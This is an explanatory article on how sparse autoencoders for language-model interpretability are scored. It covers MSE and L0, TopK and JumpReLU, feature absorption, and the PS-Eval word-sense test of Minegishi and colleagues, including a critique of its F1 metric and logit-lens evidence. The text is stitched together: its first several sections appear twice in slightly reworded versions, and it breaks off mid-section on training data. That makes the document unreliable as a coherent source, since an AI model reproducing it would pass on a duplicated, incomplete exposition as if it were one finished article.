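# Sparse autoencoder metrics and the separation of word senses: the ICLR 2025 study by Minegishi and colleagues

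## What sparse autoencoders are for and how they are usually scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can understand. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues at the University of Tokyo asked whether those parts distinguish the meanings of a single word, such as "space". They found that SAEs designed to do better on the two usual scores do not necessarily separate meanings any better. They released the paper as a preprint in January 2025 and presented it that year at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

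### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the Tokyo experiments, each activation has 768 numbers. A neuron, loosely speaking, is one position in the vector.

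Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that is active on a single kind of thing is called monosemantic.

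"Polysemous" sounds like "polysemantic" but describes words. "Space" is polysemous because it can mean outer space or the gap between someone's teeth. A neuron can be polysemantic without any polysemous word being involved. For example, one neuron can respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests, though no ambiguous word connects them. Minegishi and colleagues keep the terms separate but assume that a word with several meanings is a natural source of polysemantic activity. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because they test words but draw a conclusion about SAE features in general.

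It is not settled why individual neurons respond to such a mix of concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this view, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and it represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. This causes interference, because when one concept is present, others with overlapping directions look slightly present too. Interference stays low if each concept is rare, since few of them then occur together.

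Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored only the two most important. It stored all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. They left open how much of this carries over to full-sized models.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE is a method of looking for the directions that the hypothesis predicts. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Each entry, together with its strength on a given token, is a feature. The expansion ratio is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activation. Minegishi and colleagues used a ratio of 32 by default, which gives 24,576 features for GPT-2 small.

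Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature:

f(x) = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets most of the strengths to zero and leaves none of them negative. The decoder then adds the features back up:

x̂ = D f(x) + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, each of length one, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a large number of activations to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

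loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the L1 norm of the strengths, which is their sum, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ penalizes the use of features more heavily.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), and the offsets are zero. All three neurons are active, but none means much on its own. Suppose also that the dictionary has six entries, including an "outer space" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a "noun" direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Twice the "outer space" direction plus once the "noun" direction equals x. The SAE can therefore represent the activation with two interpretable features, at strengths 2 and 1, and leave the other four at zero.

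### MSE, L0 and the frontier between them

Researchers usually report two numbers. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. L0 is the average number of features per token with a strength above zero, and lower means sparser. The example above has an error of 0 and an L0 of 2.

L0 is the natural measure to report because it counts the features a person would have to read. It is awkward to train on because training works by small adjustments, and lowering a feature's strength from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust. The same change lowers the L1 norm by 0.1, which gives training a slope to follow.

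*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the side effects of this substitute. L1 penalises the size of a strength as well as its presence. In the example with λ = 0.2, the exact code has a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Weakening the "outer space" strength to 1.9 adds a squared error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.58, for a total of 0.59. The slightly wrong code therefore has a lower loss, even though it is no sparser. Shrinking every strength while lengthening every direction would also lower the L1 norm and change nothing else, so the directions must have length one.

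There is a trade-off between MSE and L0. A larger λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. Training SAEs with different values of λ and plotting their MSE against L0 gives a curve. The best attainable points form the Pareto frontier, where no SAE can improve one score without worsening the other. By this measure, a new SAE design is progress if it moves the frontier towards lower values of both.

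### Two ways to a better trade-off

One way to lower MSE is to add features, because a longer dictionary is more likely to contain a direction close to the one needed to reconstruct a token's activation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of increasing size at OpenAI, up to 16 million features on GPT-4. They found that MSE fell along a smooth curve as the number of features grew. They also warned that comparing MSE across sizes is not quite fair, since a bigger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach regardless of what the features are like.

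The other way is to change σ. Most SAEs of 2023, including the one Bricken and colleagues trained, used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Small positive scores still get through. Some come from interference rather than the concept in question, and each one adds to L0. Lowering the offset c removes them but also lowers the strengths that should be kept.

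In June 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed TopK for language models, adapting an older idea. It keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets all the others to zero. L0 is then k by construction, the L1 term disappears from the loss, and so does the pressure to shrink strengths. A month later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed JumpReLU, which has a positive threshold θ that training sets separately for each feature:

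JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is the step function, equal to 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. A score above θ passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero. Unlike TopK, this lets the number of active features vary from token to token. Four invented scores show the difference:

| Score before σ | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
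| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L0 is usually only reported, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues included it in the training loss for their JumpReLU SAEs. Because L0 has no usable slope, they used a straight-through estimator, which supplies an artificial derivative only when a score is very close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. TopK had already outperformed ReLU in OpenAI's experiments.

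### From a better trade-off to better features

It is easy to slide from these results to a conclusion about the features. The reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues attack has three steps:

1. Researchers build SAEs to find monosemantic features.
2. A code that is both sparse and accurate should consist of such features.
3. So an SAE with a better MSE/L0 trade-off has better features.

Bricken and colleagues wanted units more monosemantic than neurons, and to a fair degree they succeeded. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary of that work, describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater, who was not told which were features and which were neurons, scored the features as far more interpretable.

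The claim about sparse and accurate codes is weaker. It has some mathematical support, since a sparse vector can often be recovered from a projection into fewer dimensions. But the standard result assumes the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them, and more than one dictionary may fit.

Suppose a model stores two facts about a noun, "animal" and "plural", as perpendicular directions. "Dog" has the first, "tables" has the second, "dogs" has both and "table" has neither, and the four kinds of noun are equally common. A dictionary of these two directions reconstructs everything perfectly, with an average L0 of (1 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. Now suppose we add a third feature that points halfway between them and replaces both on "dogs". Reconstruction is still perfect, and the average L0 drops to 0.75. The L1 penalty also drops, because one strength of about 1.41 replaces two strengths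 of 1. The larger dictionary is at least as good on both reconstruction and sparsity, but its "plural" feature no longer activates on "dogs", so anyone using that feature to find plurals would miss all the plural animal nouns.

Demian Till (2024) made this kind of argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from the same year, tested it. Its data consisted of pairs of properties, such as a colour and a shape, and the SAEs mostly learned the pairs instead of the single properties. This mostly held even when 75% of the examples showed only one property. The networks were very small, with two hidden dimensions.

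Something similar happens in real models, though. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B in which one feature seemed to detect words starting with "s" but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" included the "starts with s" direction instead, and when the researchers removed that direction from it, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. They found this pattern, which they call absorption, in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

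A defender could reply that "plural animal" and "short" are both intelligible concepts, so these features are still monosemantic, even if the division is odd. I think this partly answers the invented case, but it does not answer the result in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), *Sparse but Wrong*.

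## What sparse autoencoders are for and how they are usually scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) asked whether those parts distinguish the meanings of a single word, such as "space". They found that SAEs designed to do better on the two usual scores do not necessarily separate meanings any better. The group, at the University of Tokyo, released the paper as a preprint in January 2025 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

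### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the Tokyo experiments. A neuron is, loosely speaking, one position in the vector.

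Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that is active on a single kind of thing is called monosemantic.

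The similar-sounding term "polysemous" describes words. "Space" is polysemous because it can mean the region where astronauts float or the gap between someone's teeth. Polysemantic activity can occur without a polysemous word, since no ambiguous word connects Korean text with HTTP requests. Minegishi and colleagues keep the terms separate but assume that a word with several meanings is a natural source of polysemantic activity. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because it is about SAE features in general and their test is about words.

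The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this view, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and it represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept makes others look slightly present too. This interference stays low if each concept is rare, since few of them then occur together.

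Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. They left open how much of this carries over to full-sized models.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

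If the hypothesis is right, it makes sense to look for directions, and an SAE is one way to do so. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Each direction, together with its strength on a given token, is a feature. The expansion ratio is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activation. Minegishi and colleagues used a ratio of 32 by default, which gives 24,576 features for GPT-2 small.

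Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature:

f(x) = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function (the "activation function") that sets many of the strengths to zero and leaves none of them negative. The decoder then adds the features back up:

x̂ = D f(x) + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, each of length one, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a large number of activations to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

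loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sum of the strengths (their L1 norm) multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ penalizes the use of features more heavily.

In an invented example, an activation has only three numbers, x = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), and the offsets are zero. All three neurons are active, and none of them means much alone. The dictionary has six entries, including an "outer space" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a "noun" direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Twice the "outer space" direction plus the "noun" direction equals x exactly. The SAE can therefore replace three numbers that are hard to interpret with two that are easier to interpret, a strength of 2 for "outer space" and 1 for "noun", with the other four features at zero.

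### MSE, L0 and the frontier between them

Researchers usually report two numbers. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. L0 is the number of features with a strength above zero, averaged over tokens, and lower means sparser. The example above has an error of 0 and an L0 of 2.

L0 is the natural measure to report because it is the number of features a person would have to read on a typical token. It is awkward to train on because training makes small changes, and lowering a feature's strength from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the count, so L0 provides no gradient. The same change lowers the L1 norm by 0.1, so the loss uses L1 instead.

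*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes side effects of the L1 substitute. L1 penalises the size of a strength as well as its presence. In the example with λ = 0.2, the exact code has a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Weakening the "outer space" strength to 1.9 adds a squared error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.58, for a total of 0.59. The slightly wrong code has the lower loss, though it is no sparser. Shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match would also lower the L1 norm without changing anything else. Fixing the length of the directions at one prevents this.

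With a larger λ, fewer features are active and the reconstruction gets worse. Training SAEs with different values of λ and plotting MSE against L0 gives a curve. The best attainable points form the Pareto frontier, where no SAE can improve on one score without getting worse on the other. Under this scoring, a new design counts as progress if it moves the frontier towards lower MSE and L0.

### Two ways to a better trade-off

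One way to lower MSE is to add features, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain directions close to those in a given activation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of increasing size at OpenAI, up to 16 million features on GPT-4, and found that MSE fell along a smooth curve as the number of features grew. They also warned that comparing MSE across sizes is not quite fair, since a bigger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach.

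The other way is to change σ. Early SAEs, including the one Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023, used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Small positive scores get through even when the concept is absent, and each one adds to L0. Lowering the offset c removes them but also lowers the strengths of concepts that are present.

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues applied TopK, an idea from 2013, to language models. It keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets all the others to zero. L0 is then k by construction, the L1 term disappears from the loss, and so does the pressure to shrink strengths. A month later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed JumpReLU, which has a positive threshold θ that training sets separately for each feature:

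JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is the step function, equal to 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. A score above θ passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero. Unlike TopK, this lets the number of active features vary from token to token. Four invented scores show the difference:

| Score before σ | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
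| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with L0 itself in the loss, instead of the usual L1. L0 has no useful slope for training, so they used a straight-through estimator, a substitute derivative that applies only when a score lies very close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. TopK had already beaten ReLU in the OpenAI experiments.

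### From a better trade-off to better features

It is easy to slide from these results to a conclusion about the features. The reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues attack has three steps:

1. Researchers build SAEs to find monosemantic features.
2. A code that is both sparse and accurate should consist of such features.
3. So an SAE with a better MSE/L0 trade-off has better features.

Bricken and colleagues wanted units more monosemantic than neurons, and to a fair degree they got them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of that work, describes how they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A blinded human rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

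The claim about sparse and accurate codes is weaker. It has some mathematical support, because one can often recover a sparse vector from a projection into fewer dimensions. But the standard version of that result assumes the directions are known. An SAE has to learn them too, and more than one dictionary may fit.

Suppose a model stores two facts about a noun, "animal" and "plural", as two directions at right angles. "Dog" has only the "animal" direction, "tables" has only the "plural" one, "dogs" has both and "table" has neither, and the four kinds of noun are equally common. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs every noun perfectly, with an average L0 of (1 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. Now add a third feature pointing halfway between them, and let it replace both on "dogs". Reconstruction is still perfect, and the average L0 drops to 0.75. The L1 penalty also drops, because one strength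 of about 1.41 replaces two strengths of 1. The larger dictionary is therefore better as measured by MSE and L0, but its "plural" feature is inactive on "dogs", so anyone using that feature to find plurals would miss every plural animal noun.

Demian Till (2024) made this kind of argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, and a post from the same year, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, describes a test of it. The data consisted of pairs of properties, like a colour and a shape, and the SAEs mostly learned the pairs instead of the single properties. They still mostly did so when 75% of the examples showed only one property. The networks were very small, with two hidden dimensions.

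Something similar happens in real models, though. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s" but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" also contained the "starts with s" direction. Switching that feature off changed the model's answer about the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the direction from it. They call this pattern absorption and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

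Features that stand for "plural animal" and "short" could still be called monosemantic, since both concepts are intelligible, if oddly divided. This defense has some force here but less against the toy model in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which had 50 known directions, with 11 present at a time on average. An SAE limited to five active features reached an MSE of 2.73 by blending directions that tend to occur together. An SAE that the researchers built by hand from the true directions, with the same limit, had a higher MSE of 4.88. The dictionaries were the same size, so extra features cannot explain the gap. With only five active features to cover an average of eleven directions, each feature lowers the error by including parts of other directions that often occur with its own.

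When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed 11 active features, the trained SAE did learn the true directions. So the claim can hold when L0 is right, but a lower L0 is not always better, and for a language model the right value has to be estimated. Too high an L0 also harms recovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites a synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the known directions at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. The survey treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity.

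Gao and colleagues, who had improved the frontier, wrote that this was not the end goal. An infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, they noted, could reconstruct everything perfectly while its features had no structure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had also improved the frontier, checked interpretability separately and found JumpReLU features about as interpretable as TopK ones, which is reassuring but not an improvement. The Tokyo paper therefore challenges the habit of comparing SAEs by this frontier more than a view anyone had defended.

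The habit is understandable, since Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of ground-truth labels, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really represents. People have, however, labelled which uses of a word share a meaning and which differ, and Minegishi and colleagues built their test, PS-Eval, on labels of that kind.

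## How the word-sense test works

PS-Eval takes its sentences and labels from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced to test whether a model represents a word differently in different contexts. Minegishi and colleagues added the prompt, the comparison of features and the scoring.

### Where the word pairs come from

Each item in WiC has a label and two short texts that share a noun or a verb. The texts are usage examples from the reference works WordNet (a database that sorts English words by sense), VerbNet and Wiktionary. The label is "same" if both examples illustrate the same sense of the shared word and "different" otherwise, so it depends on how lexicographers divided each word into senses.

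WordNet divides words very finely, listing more than 40 senses for the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose two senses were direct neighbours in WordNet's network or shared one of its 44 broad categories. They then asked people to judge samples without a dictionary. People agreed with the labels on 80% of the remaining pairs but only 57% of the removed pairs, which is not much better than guessing.

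Half the pairs in WiC are labeled as having the same meaning and half as having different meanings. Both contexts in a pair use the same word, so a method that ignores context can do no better than chance. Minegishi and colleagues kept only the pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so that each word has one activation to examine. This left 1,112 pairs, 556 with each label.

If people match the labels 80% of the time, an SAE that divides words as people do should score about 0.8. The 80% figure comes from WiC as a whole, so it may differ somewhat for the single-token words. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both creators of WiC, examines such disagreements more closely. Annotators re-examined 140 language-model answers that had been counted as errors on new WiC-style pairs from WordNet, and judged the model to be right in 76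 of them. The sample contained only apparent errors, so this doesn't show that half of all the labels are wrong. But many of the disputed cases were about where one sense ends and another begins. For example, one model treated a social club and a decision-making body as two senses of "club", while the label treated them as one.

### Reading the word after its context

To get an activation for each text, Minegishi and colleagues put it into a fixed prompt:

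{context}. The {target word} means

One of the prompts for the word "space" is "The space between his teeth. The space means". Minegishi and colleagues run the prompt through GPT-2 small and take the activation at the second "space", by default from layer 4 of 12.

They say they use a fixed format because it makes the right token easy to find. Repeating the word also lets the model use context that comes after the first occurrence. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Two of the PS-Eval sentences are "The ball rolled into the corner pocket" and "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded". They are identical up to the word "ball", so GPT-2 computes the same activation for "ball" in both, and any given SAE must produce the same features. By the second "ball", the model has processed the words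 about the pocket or the fire alarm and can use them.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested this idea on Mistral-7B, a much larger model. They wrote sentences with identical openings and different endings, put each sentence in the prompt twice, and looked only at activations from the second copy of the opening. These activations were typically closer together when the endings had similar meanings, so information from the endings had reached the openings. Their prompts repeated the whole sentence, though, and asked the model to rewrite it. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, found that repetition also helps with labelling individual tokens, but they fine-tuned their models and argue that the full benefit requires it.

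GPT-2 small had no such fine-tuning, and PS-Eval repeats one word. The model has access to the whole context in the prompt, but it may not carry the relevant part over to the word's second occurrence. If the activation at layer 4 doesn't yet reflect the word's sense, no SAE trained on that layer can recover it, and a low score would be partly due to the model.

The prompt also suits nouns better than verbs. For example, it follows "This will save you a lot of time" with "The save means", which puts a verb where a noun belongs. Verbs make up roughly half of WiC, so separate PS-Eval scores for nouns and verbs would be useful.

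### From top features to scores

For each activation, PS-Eval finds the strongest SAE feature, called the top feature. The test then compares the top features of the two contexts, ignoring their strength and all other features.

Minegishi and colleagues illustrate the labels with three contexts for "space". In one, astronauts walk in outer space. In another, people stop at an open space in the jungle, and the third is the space between someone's teeth. WiC treats the jungle and the teeth as the same meaning, and the astronauts and the teeth as different meanings. Each pair can come out in two ways:

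| | Jungle and teeth (same meaning) | Astronauts and teeth (different meanings) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different top features | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" only means that the top features match. Suppose an "outer space" feature is strongest in the astronaut context and a "gap" feature is strongest in the other two. The SAE then gets one true positive and one true negative, a perfect result. If a general "space" feature is strongest in all three contexts, the SAE gets one true positive and one false positive.

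An SAE could also have one feature for open ground and another for narrow gaps. It would get the astronaut example right and the jungle example wrong, even though a clearing and a gap between teeth are arguably different things. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of disagreement, and here it would penalize an SAE for having more specific features.

PS-Eval sorts all 1,112 pairs into these four cells and computes five scores from the counts:

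| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Share of all pairs in which the top features agree with the label |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Balance of precision and recall (their harmonic mean) |
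| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of different-meaning pairs with different top features |

Since the two kinds of pair are equally common, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity comes closest to measuring whether an SAE separates meanings, but an SAE can also score well on it if its top features differ in every pair, even when the meaning is the same.

### What a useless SAE would score

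A useful baseline for these scores is a hypothetical SAE that has the same top feature on every token, whatever the word means. All 556 same-meaning pairs would be true positives and all 556 different-meaning pairs would be false positives. Recall would be 1 and precision 0.5, so F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667.

The second picks its top feature for each context at random from the 24,576 features in the default SAE. Two contexts therefore have a 1 in 24,576 chance of matching, which makes recall about 0.00004 and specificity about 0.99996. The expected number of matches in the whole dataset is 0.05, so precision is usually undefined. If a match does occur, it is equally likely to be right or wrong.

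| Imaginary SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same top feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Random top features | 0.5 | near 0 | 0.5 | near 0 | near 1 |

Minegishi and colleagues make a mistake when they calculate the random case in an appendix. They divide one by the number of possible pairs of different features, about 302 million, to get the chance of a match. That gives the chance of drawing one particular pair, which is about 12,000 times too small. Their conclusion still holds, because recall is close to zero either way.

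They use this case to warn against relying on specificity alone, and recommend accuracy or F1 as "safer options" because these are class-balanced. This is right about accuracy, which is 0.5 for both useless SAEs. It is wrong about F1, which is 0.667 for one and almost zero for the other. True negatives don't appear in the formula for F1 at all. If an SAE has matching top features in a share p of pairs, regardless of meaning, its F1 is

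F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

This rises steadily with p, so an SAE can raise its F1 from 0 to 0.667 just by having the same top feature more often, without separating any meanings.

F1 can even rank two SAEs in the wrong order. Suppose one has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2, and another has 0.6 on both. The second is more accurate (0.60 against 0.55) and much better at telling different meanings apart. But its F1 is 0.60, while the first SAE's is 0.667, the same score an SAE would get if its top feature never changed.

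In the same appendix material, Minegishi and colleagues give a possible correction, which averages the usual F1 with a second F1 for pairs with different top features. The second F1 uses true negatives where the usual one uses true positives. If an undefined score counts as zero, both useless SAEs then get about 0.33. Accuracy is simpler and serves much the same purpose, so it is probably the better choice for a reader who wants one number from PS-Eval.

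### Whether top features stand for meanings

All of these scores assume that the top feature has something to do with the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues checked this for three words with the logit lens, a technique from 2020. At its last step, GPT-2 multiplies the activation by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with high scores are its likeliest predictions for what comes next. The logit lens applies that matrix early. Here the researchers applied it to the top feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, and listed the seven tokens with the highest scores. Some of them were:

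| Word | Context | High-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| space | Astronauts in outer space | flight, plane, shuttle, gravity |
| space | Gap between teeth | Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated |
| save | Saving time | Save, ulative, Saving, WhatsApp |
| save | Putting family photographs in a drawer | eLL, Cache, Sanctuary, orage |
| ball | A dance | oons, istics, oon, park |
| ball | A ball on a pool table | handler, player, ball, hand |

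The lists for "space" separate its two senses well. The first is about flight and the second about room, although "shuttle" is on both. The lists for "save" are less clear. The tokens "Save" and "Saving" would fit nearly any use of the verb, and several others are unrelated fragments. The authors interpret the second list as being about saving computer data, which doesn't match the sentence about photographs. But "Cache", "Sanctuary" and "orage" (perhaps from "storage") suggest keeping something somewhere, so the feature may fit the sentence better than their description does.

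The evidence for "ball" is weak. Most of the tokens listed for the dance sense are endings of words that begin with "ball", such as "balloons" and "ballistics". The token "park" is more likely to come from "ballpark" than to indicate a social gathering, as the authors interpret it, and nothing else on the list suggests a dance. This feature seems to respond to the spelling of "ball". The top feature in the other context is different and does relate to ball games, so PS-Eval counts the pair as a true negative. The SAE is therefore scored as separating two meanings, although only one of the features appears to represent a meaning.

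Minegishi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the two lists for "space" and asked whether the hidden word had the same meaning in both. GPT-4 classified the meanings as different, but described the first as a vehicle for travelling in outer space, which "space" cannot mean. The researchers did not report this check for "save" or "ball", where it would have been more informative. These three words are enough to show that a top feature can represent a sense, but estimating how often it does would take a random sample of the 1,112 pairs.

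### When the top feature hides the answer

The opposite error is also possible, where an SAE separates two senses but PS-Eval counts it as a failure. An SAE might have three features for "bank", one that responds to the word itself, one to finance and one to rivers. In a sentence about loans their strengths are 5, 3 and 0, and in a sentence about fishing they are 5, 0 and 3. The second and third features clearly distinguish the senses, but the word feature is strongest both times, so the pair is a false positive. An SAE with only the word feature would get the same score on this pair.

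The example is realistic, since Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found features in GPT-2 SAEs that respond about equally to two senses of a word. Such a feature may also be monosemantic in the ordinary sense, if it responds only to the word "bank". If it is the top feature, we learn little about whether the SAE's other features are good.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest that future versions compare the whole distribution of features instead. In the "bank" example, one could treat each set of strengths as a vector and compute the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they share no active features. The distance between the loan and fishing sentences is 1 − 25/34, or about 0.26. Two sentences about loans with the same strengths would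 have a distance of 0. The SAE with only a word feature would give 0 for both pairs, so this measure distinguishes it from the better SAE.

Their paper already uses cosine distance for another purpose, but only on different-meaning pairs. A proper test would also need same-meaning pairs, because a large distance between different-meaning pairs is informative only if the distance between same-meaning pairs is smaller.

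Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also object to evaluations that mainly check whether a neuron is active, and cite PS-Eval as an example. This description is not quite accurate, because PS-Eval looks at the top feature, and a feature can be active without being the top one. Their alternative measures how much each feature's strengths differ between concepts. If the concepts were the two senses of "bank", the finance and river features would get the highest possible score and the word feature would get zero. However, they used categories such as parts of speech and news topics, and their score doesn't compare all the features of two particular contexts, which is what Minegishi and colleagues propose.

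Comparing whole vectors would require a cut-off distance beyond which two uses of a word count as having different meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had already compared whole vectors this way for ordinary language models when they introduced WiC, choosing the cut-off on a separate set of pairs. Their best accuracy was 65.5%, with the large version of Google's BERT.

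## What the test found, and how far it supports the claim

Minegishi and colleagues used PS-Eval to compare SAEs of different widths, with different activation functions, and from different parts of GPT-2 small. When width varies, the PS-Eval results mostly match the usual scores. The main evidence against those scores is that ReLU did better on PS-Eval than JumpReLU and TopK, which were designed to improve on it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the SAEs being compared differ greatly in sparsity.

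### Training on the test's own text

The default SAE uses ReLU, takes activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, and has an expansion ratio of 32 and a λ of 0.05. It is trained on text from WiC, which also supplies the test pairs.

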